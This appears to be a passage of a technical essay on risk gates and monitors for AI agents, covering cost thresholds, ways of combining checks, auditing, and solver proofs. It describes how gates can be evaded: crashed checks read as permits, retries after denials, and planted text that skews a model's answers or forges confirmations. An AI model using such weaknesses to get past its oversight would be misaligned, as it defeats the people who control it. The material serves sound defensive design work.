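With these losses, a gate should never send actions to a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful ones. Even the 17% catch rate from early in a session is too low to justify review. The gate should instead pass every action with a risk score below 0.048 and block the rest.

A resolver that catches 89% of harmful actions makes a delay worthwhile over a much narrower range of p than a perfect resolver does. At p = 0.5, for example, delaying has an expected loss of 1 + 0.5 × 0.11 × 100 = 6.5, because some harmful actions still get through, while blocking has an expected loss of 2.5.

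The required catch rate of 21% depends on the penalties. If the penalty for a needless block were 20 instead of 5, the required rate would drop to 6%, and it would make sense to ask even Anthropic's testers about actions with a roughly 7% to 18% chance of harm. Reducing D, the penalty for asking, from 1 to 0.6 would lower the required rate from 21% to 12.6%.

Reviewers who also reject harmless actions need a higher catch rate, one that exceeds their rate of false rejections by 21 percentage points. In Ji and colleagues' stress test, auto mode's classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it evaluated and 32% of the safe ones. On that workload, delaying actions until the classifier decided on them would not be worthwhile even if the wait had no downside.

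Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, make a similar calculation for a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assign losses close to those used here, with 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, and add the expected loss from the reviewer's mistakes to the loss for each review. They also show that review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases sent for review, which in their test required the reviewer to be right about 93% of the time. When they applied the model to ten other river stations, sending every case to review gave the lowest loss at eight, but only with a perfect reviewer who had unlimited time.

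### Evidence before a deadline

A delay is more useful if it gives the gate information it lacked. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents that manage mobile phone networks. An agent might propose putting a little-used cell (the area that one antenna serves) into sleep mode. This is safe only if the neighbouring cells can carry the traffic, and the proposal doesn't show whether they can.

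The gate first makes local checks, then commits the action, rejects it, or holds it and records the reason, such as a conflict with another agent's plan. For a held action, it fetches evidence about the neighbouring cells if time and the data allowance permit, and automated verifiers then vote. The action can proceed only if all of them approve. One veto rejects it, and a mixture of approvals and undecided votes sends it to a person. If the evidence arrives late or incomplete, the gate rejects the action. If the gate can't fetch the evidence at all, it allows the action only if it is reversible, was held merely for moderate risk, and has an estimated risk within a stricter limit.

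For coding agents, *Shall We Approve?* runs a command to get a report of its effects, then decides whether to keep the result. The approving model's instructions warn that a command may be unsafe even if no network or credential effect was recorded. If the model approves, the system keeps the state the run produced, so the changes that take effect are the ones the model reviewed.

### Approvals that go out of date

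Most gates run the command only after approval, and circumstances can change during the wait. Suppose the gate asks about the branch deletion at noon. At one o'clock a colleague adds new work to one of the branches, and at two the user approves the deletion based on the noon list. Approval would have been sensible at noon, but the deletion now destroys the colleague's new work.

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, argues that whoever resolves a delay must judge the action against the current state, not the state when the gate first held it. Even with a fresh check just before execution, something can change between the check and the action. Fernandez proves that if other processes can intervene at any moment, only a single indivisible step that both checks and acts can rule this out. The problem disappears if nothing else can touch the system. On a shared server, for example,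 the gate could have Git delete a branch only if it still points to the version that the user saw.

The mobile network gate works much the same way. Just before releasing an action, it checks that the relevant settings still have the version number they had at approval, and it rejects the action if they don't. Such refusals can make a useful command miss its deadline. In a radio emulation, Liu and colleagues had a script resend each refused command immediately, which raised the share of commands delivered on time from 77.3% to 89.9%. Each request has a limited number of retries, and the gate re-evaluates a request only if something relevant has changed since the refusal.

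### Repeated denials

Auto mode has a limit of three denials in a row or twenty in a session, which Anthropic describes as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless session would reach twenty needless blocks after about 5,000 tool calls, so the total partly measures how long the agent has been working. Codex's limit of ten denials in the last fifty reviews avoids this problem because it doesn't count older denials.

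A limit of three in a row also allows an agent three attempts at a harmful action. If the classifier missed 17% of such attempts and its misses were independent, the chance of at least one of the three getting through would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The true figure is probably lower, because real attempts resemble one another and a classifier that catches the first will often catch the next two. But the risk from an agent that tries again is still higher than the miss rate for a single action.

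### A score that can hold but not stop

Nagata's confirmation step for people under pressure handles the end of a delay differently. The revised version of SiriusA computes a duress score, which rises when a sequence of decisions departs from the person's usual pattern and approaches irreversible harm. A high score can put an action on hold and mark it as a candidate for stopping, but stopping it also requires an independent condition, such as a verified request from the person to revoke the action or approval from a set number of family members. If no such condition is met, the action stays on hold and the system preserves the evidence.

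The rule protects people from a mistaken score, since an unusual transfer may be a fraud or a house purchase. In the cost example, at p = 0.9 and with a perfect reviewer, the expected loss is 1 for a delay and 0.5 for a block, so delaying the action adds only 0.5. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, the expected loss from a delay would be almost 79. The rule therefore depends on how reliable the confirmation is, and it would fail if a family member approved every request by reflex.

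An indefinite hold can also amount to a block. If the house purchase has to go through by five o'clock and nobody confirms it, the buyer loses the house even though the gate never returned "block".

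## Combining several checks into one verdict

Most gates use more than one check. Before the branch deletion runs, one check might compare the command with a list of forbidden ones, another might look for unmerged work, and a language model might judge whether the user asked for the deletion. If the three checks return pass, delay and block, the gate needs a rule for combining these results into one verdict.

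### The most severe verdict wins

AgentTrust uses the simplest such rule, which takes the most severe verdict in the list as the gate's verdict. With the order pass < delay < block, the three answers above give a verdict of block.

The combined verdict is the most severe one that any check returns, so the order of the checks doesn't matter. A team can also combine its security checks first, add the legal department's checks later, and get the same verdict as combining them all at once.

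Repeating a check does not change the combined verdict, because the copy returns a verdict that is already in the list. Two teams can therefore install the same check without its finding counting twice.

A worse finding never makes the combined verdict more permissive. Suppose the check for unmerged work changes from pass to delay. If another check returns block, the verdict stays at block. Otherwise it is delay. The verdict can't become milder because none of the individual results did. For the same reason, adding a check can't make the verdict more permissive.

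Because of these properties, the verdict of Nagata's gate doesn't depend on the order of the checks, as he intended, provided the checks don't change the system. The gate may also stop at the first block to save time. The verdict stays the same, but the log then lacks the findings of the checks that never ran, so the recorded reasons can depend on the order.

Two checks may both return "delay", one because the user hasn't confirmed the deletion and the other because the backup is out of date. The rule combines these into a single delay, but the user's confirmation resolves only the first problem. The designer therefore has to make the gate keep both reasons and wait until both are resolved.

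### The first matching rule wins

Many firewalls work differently. They go through a list of rules from the top, and the first rule that fits decides. Suppose a gate has these two rules, in this order:

1. If a command changes the shared server, ask the user.
2. If a command deletes data, block it.

| Command | First match wins | Most severe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a file on the laptop | block | block |
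| Delete branches from the shared server | ask | block |

Under the first-match rule, the gate blocks the local deletion but only asks about the one that could destroy a colleague's work. The extra danger makes the verdict milder because it triggers a rule that comes earlier in the list. Swapping the two rules fixes this case, but the problem is easy to miss in a list of 170 rules.

Designers accept this risk because first-match lists handle exceptions well. A team can write "allow deleting branches that start with test-" above "block all deletions". If the most severe verdict won instead, the exception would have no effect. In Claude Code's auto mode, an exception can lift a soft deny rule but not a hard one.

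### Errors and missing answers in XACML

Designers of access control systems have dealt with these questions for more than two decades. The standards body OASIS publishes XACML, a language for writing rules about who may do what with which data. Whoever writes an XACML policy picks a combining algorithm, which turns the results of its rules into one result. The policy can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable if no rule fits the request, or Indeterminate if an error prevents an answer.

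The table compares five of the algorithms in version 3.0. In the first two cases, the permit rule comes before the deny rule.

| Algorithm | Both rules match | The permit rule matches, the deny rule fails with an error | No rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| First-applicable | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
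| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |

If the deny rule came first, first-applicable would return Deny in the first case and Indeterminate in the second. The other rows would stay the same.

Deny-overrides is the most-severe-wins rule for two verdicts. Under permit-unless-deny, any Deny also wins, but an error becomes a Permit. A safety gate using this rule would treat a crashed check as a pass, so anyone who could crash a check could get past it.

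Deny-overrides handles errors more carefully, by tracking what a failed rule could have returned. If any other rule returns Deny, the result is Deny despite the error. Otherwise, if the failed rule could have denied the request, the result is Indeterminate. If it could only have permitted the request, and another rule permits it, the result is Permit, because the missing answer couldn't have changed it. OASIS keeps this treatment in its draft of version 4.0.

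A gate with a middle verdict can treat an error (Indeterminate) as a delay. The error then ranks below a block and above a pass. AgentTrust does this when it returns "review" after a technical failure.

When a missing fact delays a verdict, an XACML response can name the fact, and the requesting program can add it and try again. The response must not list as missing any fact that the request already contained. According to OASIS, this rule forces the exchange to end eventually in a Permit, a Deny or some other kind of error.

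NotApplicable is riskier, because a gate that finds nothing wrong may have failed to recognize the action. OASIS strongly recommends against treating NotApplicable as Permit in open systems, unless the rules cover every possible way of writing a request. A web address, for example, can be written in several equivalent ways, and a deny rule that matches only one of them lets the others through. If no check applies, there is no most severe verdict to take, so the designer has to choose a default.

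### Agentao's layers

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, use both ways of combining rules in a single procedure. For every tool call, the runtime goes through six layers and stops at the first one that decides:

1. Fixed safety checks deny calls that are never acceptable.
2. Read-only mode denies any tool that can change something.
3. Deny rules for the current run apply to this task only.
4. The rules of the host, the program in which Agentao is embedded, can allow, ask or deny, and the first match decides.
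5. The rules of the chosen permission mode work the same way.
6. The tool's default is either to ask for confirmation or to allow the call.

The top three layers can only deny, so rearranging them would never change a verdict, but the order of the layers below them matters. The mode for ordinary project work normally denies destructive commands. But if the host has a rule that allows all Git commands, that rule matches first and the branch deletion runs, unless one of the top layers denies it. A team that wants to rule out deletions for one task can add a deny rule for that run, and no allow rule can override it. Jin and colleagues put these rules near the top for this reason. Plugins can also add restrictions, by denying a call or by turning an "allow" into a request for confirmation.

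The last layer is the weak point. If no rule mentions a tool, the call runs unless someone has marked the tool as needing confirmation, which amounts to treating NotApplicable as Permit. Jin and colleagues write that ambiguous cases fail closed, meaning the action doesn't run, but the printed procedure achieves this only if the tool's description is correct. They acknowledge this dependence. They report no measurements, so there is no evidence of how often a badly placed allow rule causes trouble.

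### Averages, sums and false alarms

Scores give a designer more ways to combine checks, but averaging is usually a bad one. If one check gives an action 0.9 and three others give it 0.1, the average is 0.3, and a gate that delays actions scoring 0.5 or higher lets it run. Adding four more checks that return 0.1 lowers the average to 0.2. The gate becomes more permissive because checks that find no problem of their own dilute the high score from the one that did.

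Averaging makes sense when several checks estimate the same quantity. If three models each estimate the chance that the deletion destroys unmerged work, their average is often more reliable than a single estimate. But if one check looks for lost work and another for leaked passwords, a low chance of a leak is no evidence that the work is safe.

Taking the most severe verdict avoids this dilution but ignores accumulation. Suppose an action carries ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of doing harm, and every check passes anything below 10%. All ten checks return pass, so the gate passes the action. The chance of at least one harm is

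1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

POLAR has the same blind spot when it gives a sequence of calls the score of its weakest step.

The 40% figure assumes that the hazards are independent. If all ten always occurred together, the chance of any harm would be 5%, and if no two could occur together, it would be 50%. In general, the chance of at least one harm lies between the largest single probability and the sum of the probabilities, so a cautious designer can use the sum without knowing how the hazards are related. Expected losses add up whether or not the hazards are independent, so ten hazards that each have a 5% chance of doing 100 units of separate damage have a combined expected loss of 50.

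Adding probabilities counts a hazard twice when two checks cover it. The designer should first group the checks by hazard and settle on one estimate for each group, then add those estimates. Suppose two models put the chance of losing work at 0.2 and 0.3, and a third check puts the chance of a leak at 0.05. If the designer settles on 0.25 for lost work, the total is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 instead of 0.55.

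False alarms accumulate as well. If ten independent checks each stop 1% of harmless actions, and any one of them is enough to stop an action, the gate stops

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

of harmless actions. To keep the total at 1%, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%. The total is lower if the checks tend to flag the same harmless actions. AgentTrust's false positive rate rose almost fourfold in this way when Yang added a language model's verdicts to those of the rules.

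A designer could instead require at least two of the ten checks to object. At the same rates, the share of harmless actions stopped drops to 0.4%. But if only one check looks for leaked passwords, that check alone can never stop a leak. This rule also loses the protection against repeats, because a check installed twice could stop an action by itself.

### How many medium risks equal one high risk?

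A designer who has only risk labels may be tempted to attach numbers to them and add those up. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, do this in Risk-Aware Causal Gating, a method that decides which tools an agent can see at each step. It treats reading a file as low risk, moving a file as medium risk because the agent can undo it, and sending an email or deleting a file as high risk. The method looks for a sequence of steps that reaches the user's goal with the lowest total

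score = (sum of step costs) + λ · (sum of risk weights).

Each step adds 1 to the score, plus its risk weight multiplied by the penalty λ, which is 2 by default. The risk weights are 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high. A medium step therefore adds 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and a high step adds 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. Lower scores are better, so two medium steps, which total 6, are chosen over one high step. Three medium steps tie with one high step at 9, and four total 12, so the single high step is chosen instead.

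Raising the penalty λ doesn't make four medium steps preferable to one high step. The four medium steps score 4 + 4λ and the high step scores 1 + 4λ, so the high step's score is always 3 lower. An operator who sets λ to 1,000 to be extremely cautious would still get a plan with one irreversible deletion instead of four reversible moves.

Iyer and Babu say they chose the weights so that one irreversible action is never preferred to a short chain of reversible ones. This holds for chains of two steps, but they don't say how long a "short" chain can be. They also describe 4, the weight of a high step, as the smallest whole number that makes one high step worse than two medium ones, although 3 already does so. Their main defence is that the exact value hardly matters, because the high weight and λ affect the outcome only through their product, and weights of 3 and 5 gave the same results when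 λ was adjusted to compensate.

This defence works if the safer route adds only low-risk steps, which is what their formula for setting λ assumes. It fails when the safer route contains medium-risk steps, because λ multiplies their weight too. The following comparison keeps the product at 8:

| Weight of a high step | λ | One high step | Three medium steps | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.67 | 9 | 11 | high |
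| 4 | 2 | 9 | 9 | tie |
| 5 | 1.6 | 9 | 7.8 | medium |

The labels are ordinal, so they don't determine which row is right. A designer who wants to avoid high-risk steps whenever possible could compare plans by the number of high steps and use medium steps only to break ties. For plans of up to six steps, the longest in the benchmark, a high weight of 9 at the default λ would have the same effect when a plan of medium steps is compared with one high step. The drawback of counting high steps first is that medium steps again can't add up to outweigh a high one, so a plan with a hundred medium steps would be preferred to a plan with one high step.

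The weights matter less for safety than this suggests, because a medium-risk or high-risk tool stays hidden, whatever its score, until a trusted step has established that the agent may use it, for example by confirming the recipient of an email. Iyer and Babu tested the method with a simulated agent that obeys every planted instruction if it can see the necessary tool. At every value of λ they tried, this condition kept unauthorized tools hidden and no attack succeeded. The score determined only the agent's route, so λ affected only how many tasks the agent completed: 89% at 0.5 and all of them at 2. However, Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks themselves, and a quarter of the attacks succeeded when planted text could forge a confirmation.

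### Conditions first, then a ranking

*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) makes this division of labour explicit. In its design, AI agents help coordinate care for people who live at home. When a medication device fails to record a dose, for example, the system might send a reminder, ask a relative to check, or refer the matter to a nurse.

A policy engine first removes every action that fails a condition. It checks consent, the roles of the people involved, the required approval and the quality of the data, and gives each a 1 or a 0. It multiplies the four values, so a single 0 rules the action out. This is equivalent to the most-severe-wins rule with two verdicts. A risk index must also lie within the range set for that action. If no action remains, the system refuses to act, asks for clarification or hands the case to a named person.

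The planner then ranks only the actions that remain, by

B − λ_H·H − λ_W·W − λ_U·U,

where B is the benefit to the person, H the potential harm, W the workload and U the remaining uncertainty. The λ values are weights fixed by the service's policy.

Suppose all the weights are 1. Phoning the daughter has a benefit of 0.9 and scores 0.1 on each of the three drawbacks, for a total of 0.6. A nurse's review has a benefit of 0.8, but its workload is 0.4 and its other two drawbacks add up to 0.2, so its total is 0.2. If the person has withdrawn consent for contact with the daughter, a gate that counted the lack of consent as one more drawback might still choose the phone call. Here the gate removes the call before ranking the options, so the call's lower workload cannot make up for the lack of consent.

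The risk index is less well protected because it is a weighted average of the likelihood of a problem, its potential harm, the uncertainty and the departure from the person's routine. With equal weights, a hazard with the maximum harm of 1, values of 0.1 for likelihood and uncertainty, and no departure from routine gets 0.3, the same as a mild problem with 0.3 on all four. The index can therefore dilute a serious finding, even though it is part of the hard conditions. Medda and Gong limit the damage by handling emergencies separately. If someone shows signs of an acute neurological problem that meet criteria set in advance, the system follows a fixed, clinically approved procedure that the planner can't downgrade.

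Medda and Gong tested the design on 18 scripted cases, such as withdrawn consent or an outdated care plan. The full system handled all 18 as required. Without the policy engine, it handled 13 and broke the rules in the other five. The tests used no patient data, and Medda and Gong wrote both the cases and the expected outcomes, so the results show that the software does what its designers intended, but not whether it makes patients safer. They also removed other components one at a time, but never the ranking formula, so the benefit of the score is untested.

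## What an auditor can check

An auditor has to check separately whether a gate follows its rules and whether those rules protect anyone. Designers often call rule-based gates "auditable", but the word covers at least five different tests:

1. Replay: does the gate return the same verdict if someone gives it the same inputs again?
2. Reason: can the auditor name the rule or finding that decided the verdict?
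3. Reading: can a person read the whole rule, including the parts that no action has triggered yet?
4. Proof: can someone show that the gate never does a certain thing, such as passing a deletion without confirmation?
5. Measurement: how often is the verdict wrong?

A gate can pass some of these tests and fail others. If a gate blocked every command with an odd number of letters, an auditor could replay its verdicts, name the reason for each one, read the rule and prove things about it, but measurement would show that the gate is useless.

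### What the gate should record

An auditor who arrives months later can work only with what the gate wrote down at the time. For the branch deletion, a sufficient record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The user's message, "clean up old branches"; the command and the twelve branches it names; a note that three of them hold unmerged work |
| Model's judgments | Request ambiguous, risk high, probability of harm 0.3; name and version of the model |
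| Rule version | Deletion policy, version 14 |
| Verdict | Delay |
| Reason | Rule 5: high risk and an ambiguous request |
| Reviewer | The user, who saw the list of branches, kept three and approved the deletion of nine |
| Outcome | The agent deleted nine branches, and nobody asked for one back within 30 days |

Each decision's log should include the rule version, because otherwise an auditor who replays a March decision in June may be testing a policy that didn't exist in March. The model's judgments need their own entry because the model may answer differently if asked again. The reviewer's entry should include what the reviewer saw, since approving a command alone is different from approving a list of branches with their contents.

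The outcome comes last and is the easiest to leave out, but without it nobody can measure errors. The record also collects users' messages and command arguments, which may include passwords, so the team has to protect the log.

### Listing every combination

Suppose a gate makes five checks, and each returns low, medium or high. The checks can produce 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A program can run the gate's rule on all of them in less than a second, and an auditor can read the results in an afternoon.

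Suppose a gate runs five checks that each return low, medium or high, and the most severe result decides the verdict. If low means pass, medium means delay and high means block, then of the 243 possible combinations, one leads to pass, 31 lead to delay and 211 lead to block. An auditor can also confirm that raising one result by one level never makes the verdict milder, which takes 810 comparisons. If each check can also fail to answer, the number of combinations rises to 1,024.

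An auditor can check a simple formula without reading a list of every combination of scores. If a gate blocks an action whenever its largest score exceeds 0.8, anyone can see that raising a score never makes the verdict milder. Five scores between 0 and 1 with two decimals each have more than ten billion combinations, which is too many for anyone to read.

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, describe a working gate with a rule small enough to list. For each tool call, a language model answers five questions by choosing from fixed options:

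| Question | Options |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action, or only a conversation? | action, conversation |
| How clear is the request? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| Does the action risk irreversible harm or the disclosure of private data? | high, low |
| Does the tool serve the user's goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
| Does the request justify the call's arguments? | aligned, misaligned |

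Nine ordered rules then allow or deny the call, and the first one that fits decides. The options give 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 combinations, and working through the rules shows that only eight of these combinations lead to "allow". In all eight, the user wants an action and the request justifies the arguments. Six cover low-risk calls where the request is at least comprehensible and the tool isn't misaligned. The other two cover high-risk calls, which need a clear request and a tool that serves the goal directly or is a prerequisite for it.

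The full list also shows that a worse answer never turns a denial into permission in MetaPermit, although this is a common problem with first-match rules. The ninth rule, a default denial, never applies to a complete set of answers.

If the model labels the branch request ambiguous and the deletion high-risk, rule 5 denies the call and the agent must ask the user. If the model labels the same request clear and finds that the tool and arguments fit it, rule 8 allows the deletion. An auditor investigating the lost branches could therefore trace the mistake to one recorded answer.

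### Replaying a verdict

MetaPermit applies deterministic rules to a model's five answers, which can change from run to run. Ma and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each. The five answers stayed the same in all 20 runs for only 6% of the queries. The final verdict stayed the same for 42%, compared with 32% when the same model gave a verdict directly.

Ma and colleagues describe this as 31% more consistent, which is the correct ratio, but the difference is 21 queries versus 16 and could be due to chance. Some of the stability also comes from the strictness of the rules. If 88 of 96 combinations lead to a denial, many changes in the answers only move from one denied combination to another. The researchers left the model's randomness setting at the provider's default, and a different setting might give steadier answers.

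For 58% of the queries, then, an auditor who reruns the whole gate on the same inputs may get a different verdict. If the log contains the five answers, the auditor can still confirm that the rules turned them into the recorded verdict. A person has to judge from the inputs whether the answers were right.

The design can also claim a protection that the software doesn't enforce. According to Ma and colleagues, text that the agent retrieves can't affect the first two answers, because these depend only on the user's request. But the model gives all five answers in response to a single prompt that includes the results of earlier tool calls. In a test with 95 malicious calls, the researchers added text stating which answers would get a call approved. In two calls (about 2%), the answer about whether the user wanted the action shifted in the attacker's favour, and in one call (about 1%), the answer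 about clarity did. Ordinary variation may explain these changes, but the software doesn't prevent the added text from influencing either answer.

The attack changed the risk answer from high to low in 16.8% of the 95 calls. None of the calls passed the gate, because their arguments never matched what the user had asked for.

In the main tests, which used prompt injections, attacks on the model Qwen3-235B succeeded 26.5% of the time without a gate and never with MetaPermit. The share of users' tasks that the agent completed fell from 62.4% to 50.1%. The loss was much larger than this average on three sets of open-ended tasks, where completion fell from 45–69% to 9–19%. An auditor could not have found this loss by reading the 96 combinations, because the list doesn't show how often ordinary work leads to each one.

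Ma and colleagues also compared their gate, MetaPermit, with one in which the model directly answers "permit" or "deny". With Qwen3-235B, the agent completed 29.3% of a sample of tasks under MetaPermit and 12.8% under the direct verdict. They attribute the difference to the format of the answers, but the experiment can't separate the effect of MetaPermit's five questions from the effect of better instructions, because the printed instructions for MetaPermit warn at length that tool results may contain hostile text and those for the direct verdict don't.

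### Proving what a policy never does

Designers cannot list every combination when a rule depends on branch names, user groups or other inputs with a practically unlimited number of possible values. They can instead use a solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist.

Amazon's policy language Cedar makes such proofs possible for access rules. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids certain requests. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the system allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. This means the order of the policies doesn't matter.

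Suppose a team rewrites forty rules for its coding agent as twelve and wants to know whether anything has changed. A compiler translates both sets into formulas, and a solver searches for a request that one set allows and the other doesn't. If it finds none, the two sets are equivalent for every possible request, including those nobody tested. The team can also ask whether the new rules permit anything the old ones didn't. *AutoCedar* (2026) explains that if they do, the compiler returns a request as a counterexample, such as the agent deleting the branch "release-2", and the team can decide whether it meant to allow that request.

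*Cedar* (2024) calls the translation sound, complete and decidable. Any counterexample the solver reports is real, the solver finds one if it exists, and a program can compute the answer to every question. The designers achieved this by limiting what the language can express. A rule such as "forbid whatever the model considers dangerous" can be written in Cedar only if the model's answer is supplied as an input, and the proof then covers what happens after that answer.

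A proof about the policies also depends on how the system treats errors. Cedar ignores any policy that fails with an error. If the rule that forbids deleting release branches fails because data is missing, a broad "permit" policy could let the deletion through. An auditor should also check how the team prevents or detects such errors.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies a solver to a gate that also uses a language model. The gate describes each tool call with a fixed set of records. Some come directly from the system, such as whether the agent is still waiting for an approval. The model supplies only the records that require reading text, such as whether an address came from the user or from an untrusted email, and must choose from fixed values. Further records combine these with "and", "or" and "not". Fixed rules, rather than the model, compute the verdict from the records.

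Another language model drafts the rules before the gate goes into use. For each safety requirement A, the solver looks for a set of records r and a verdict v that satisfy

r is possible, the policy gives v for r, and v violates A.

If requirement A is that untrusted text must never cause data to leave the company, a solution is a combination of records for which the draft policy would allow that to happen. If the solver finds one, the designers revise the rules and run the search again. They put the policy into use only when the solver finds no solution for any requirement and a person has reviewed the rules.

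The proof takes the records as given. If the model records that an address came from the user when it actually came from a planted email, the rules will process the false record as the solver proved they would.

On a benchmark with open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded at most 0.7% of the time with ActGov, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without it. With the model DeepSeek-v4-pro, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. When Zhang and colleagues used rules developed on a different benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of the ordinary tasks. A solver that checks only safety requirements can't detect this problem, because a policy that blocks everything satisfies them all. To detect it, the designers would also have to write down which actions the gate must allow.

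### Where the gain comes from

MetaPermit and ActGov both use categories, but an auditor can check a fixed rule just as well when it uses numerical scores. Suppose one model rates the branch deletion "high" and another rates it 0.83, and a fixed rule sends actions rated high or above 0.8 to a reviewer. An auditor can read the rule and replay it from either recorded answer, but can't see how the model got from the command to its answer. A written explanation from the model helps only a little, because it may not describe what actually produced the answer.

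An explicit rule between the evidence and the verdict makes a decision easier to audit, and the earlier the rule takes over from the model, the more an auditor can check. If an action affects branches in a repository, for example, a person with the log can check whether the user's message named those branches, which is a narrower question than whether the action is dangerous. Rules can also use numbers, such as the count of branches with unmerged work.

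*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) comes close to testing this directly. It compares three versions of a gate, all given the same facts about tools and tasks: a set of logic rules, an ordinary program with hand-written checks, and a language model with the policy in its prompt. Each version had to allow or block the same 20 scenarios. In one type of scenario, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Each step may be acceptable by itself, but together they could send private data to an outside service.

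All three versions got all 20 scenarios right. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that the catalogue is small and that they designed it alongside the rules, so the result mainly shows that each version carries out the intended policy. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real use, 20 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84% by the Wilson formula.

Without the policy's explicit rules in its prompt, the language model got 15 of the 20 right. Without the rules about combinations of steps, the ordinary program got 16 right and let four harmful sequences through. The facts were the same as before, so the missing rules account for the errors.

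In a separate test, the gate had to decide which of 16 tools to admit. With the fullest evidence, the logic rules and the language model each rejected seven of the eight malicious tools and two of the eight harmless ones. The two were equally accurate, but the logic rules' mistakes were easier to trace. For example, the rules rejected a harmless tool that controls a computer's terminal because it can start other programs, run code and capture the screen. An administrator can read that reason and add an exception. Ravindran and Deochake warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness", since a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time.

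An auditor can also compare a score with outcomes if the score is presented as a probability of harm. The auditor can check the label "medium" this way only if the team has stated in advance which probabilities it covers, such as 1% to 10%.

### When labellers disagree

For many actions nobody observes an outcome, so auditors measure a gate's errors against human labels. If labellers often disagree, the error rate depends on whose labels the auditor uses.

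With ordered verdicts, some disagreements matter more than others. Suppose two teams of two labellers each sort 100 actions into pass, delay and block:

| Labels | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say pass | 40 | 40 |
| Both say delay | 15 | 25 |
| Both say block | 25 | 15 |
| One says pass, the other delay | 20 | 0 |
| One says pass, the other block | 0 | 20 |
| Alpha, ignoring the order | 0.68 | 0.68 |
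| Alpha, using the order | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Both teams agree on 80% of the actions, but team B's disagreements are about whether an action should run at once or not at all. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, can take this into account. It is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement that occurred and Dₑ the disagreement that would occur if the same labels were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives about 0. The version that ignores the order counts every disagreement equally. The ordinal version gives a disagreement more weight the more labels lie between the two categories. Each team used "pass" 100 times and "delay" and "block" 50 times each, so the distance is 75 from pass to delay and 125 from pass to block. The formula squares these distances.

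Researchers often rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard those below 0.667. By this convention, team A's labels are just good enough and team B's are not, although a measure that ignores the order of the verdicts doesn't distinguish the two teams.

The ordinal version calculates the distance between verdicts such as "delay" and "block" from how often the labellers used each category, so nobody has to set it by hand. The same disagreement can therefore count for more in one set of actions than in another. High agreement doesn't make the labels right, because two people who follow the same flawed guidelines will make the same mistakes.

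### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will legally require some of these checks for high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, such as screening job applicants, or on its role in a regulated product. A coding agent that deletes old branches would normally not be high-risk.

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't expressly require a rule version or a reason for each verdict, so a log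 could satisfy the article and still lack what an auditor needs to replay a verdict.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system, and must remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output too much. A middle verdict gives a person the chance to intervene, but it doesn't guarantee effective oversight. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

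Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance to suit its purpose. These thresholds apply to the test, so the gate itself doesn't have to produce probabilities. The provider of a gate that outputs only pass, delay or block could commit to missing fewer than 5% of harmful actions. Stopping all 59 actions in a representative sample of 59 harmful ones would support that claim with 95% confidence. The Act doesn't specify the threshold. According to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also declare the expected performance in the instructions for use.

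The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

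Different rules apply to robots. The new regulation's definition of a "safety component" includes any part intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, which appears to cover a gate that stops a robot arm from carrying water over a laptop. But the regulation also exempts machinery from most of the Act and requires the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the EU's separate machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028.

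## Lost information and ties

Grouping scores into categories discards the differences between actions in the same category. With the thresholds used so far, a gate delays every action with a 1% to 80% chance of harm, so it logs a deletion at 2% and a deletion at 70% as "delay". Both actions should wait, so the lost information doesn't affect the verdict. It matters when someone uses the log for another purpose, such as choosing which request to review first or working out how much risk an agent took last month.

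### How much information grouping keeps

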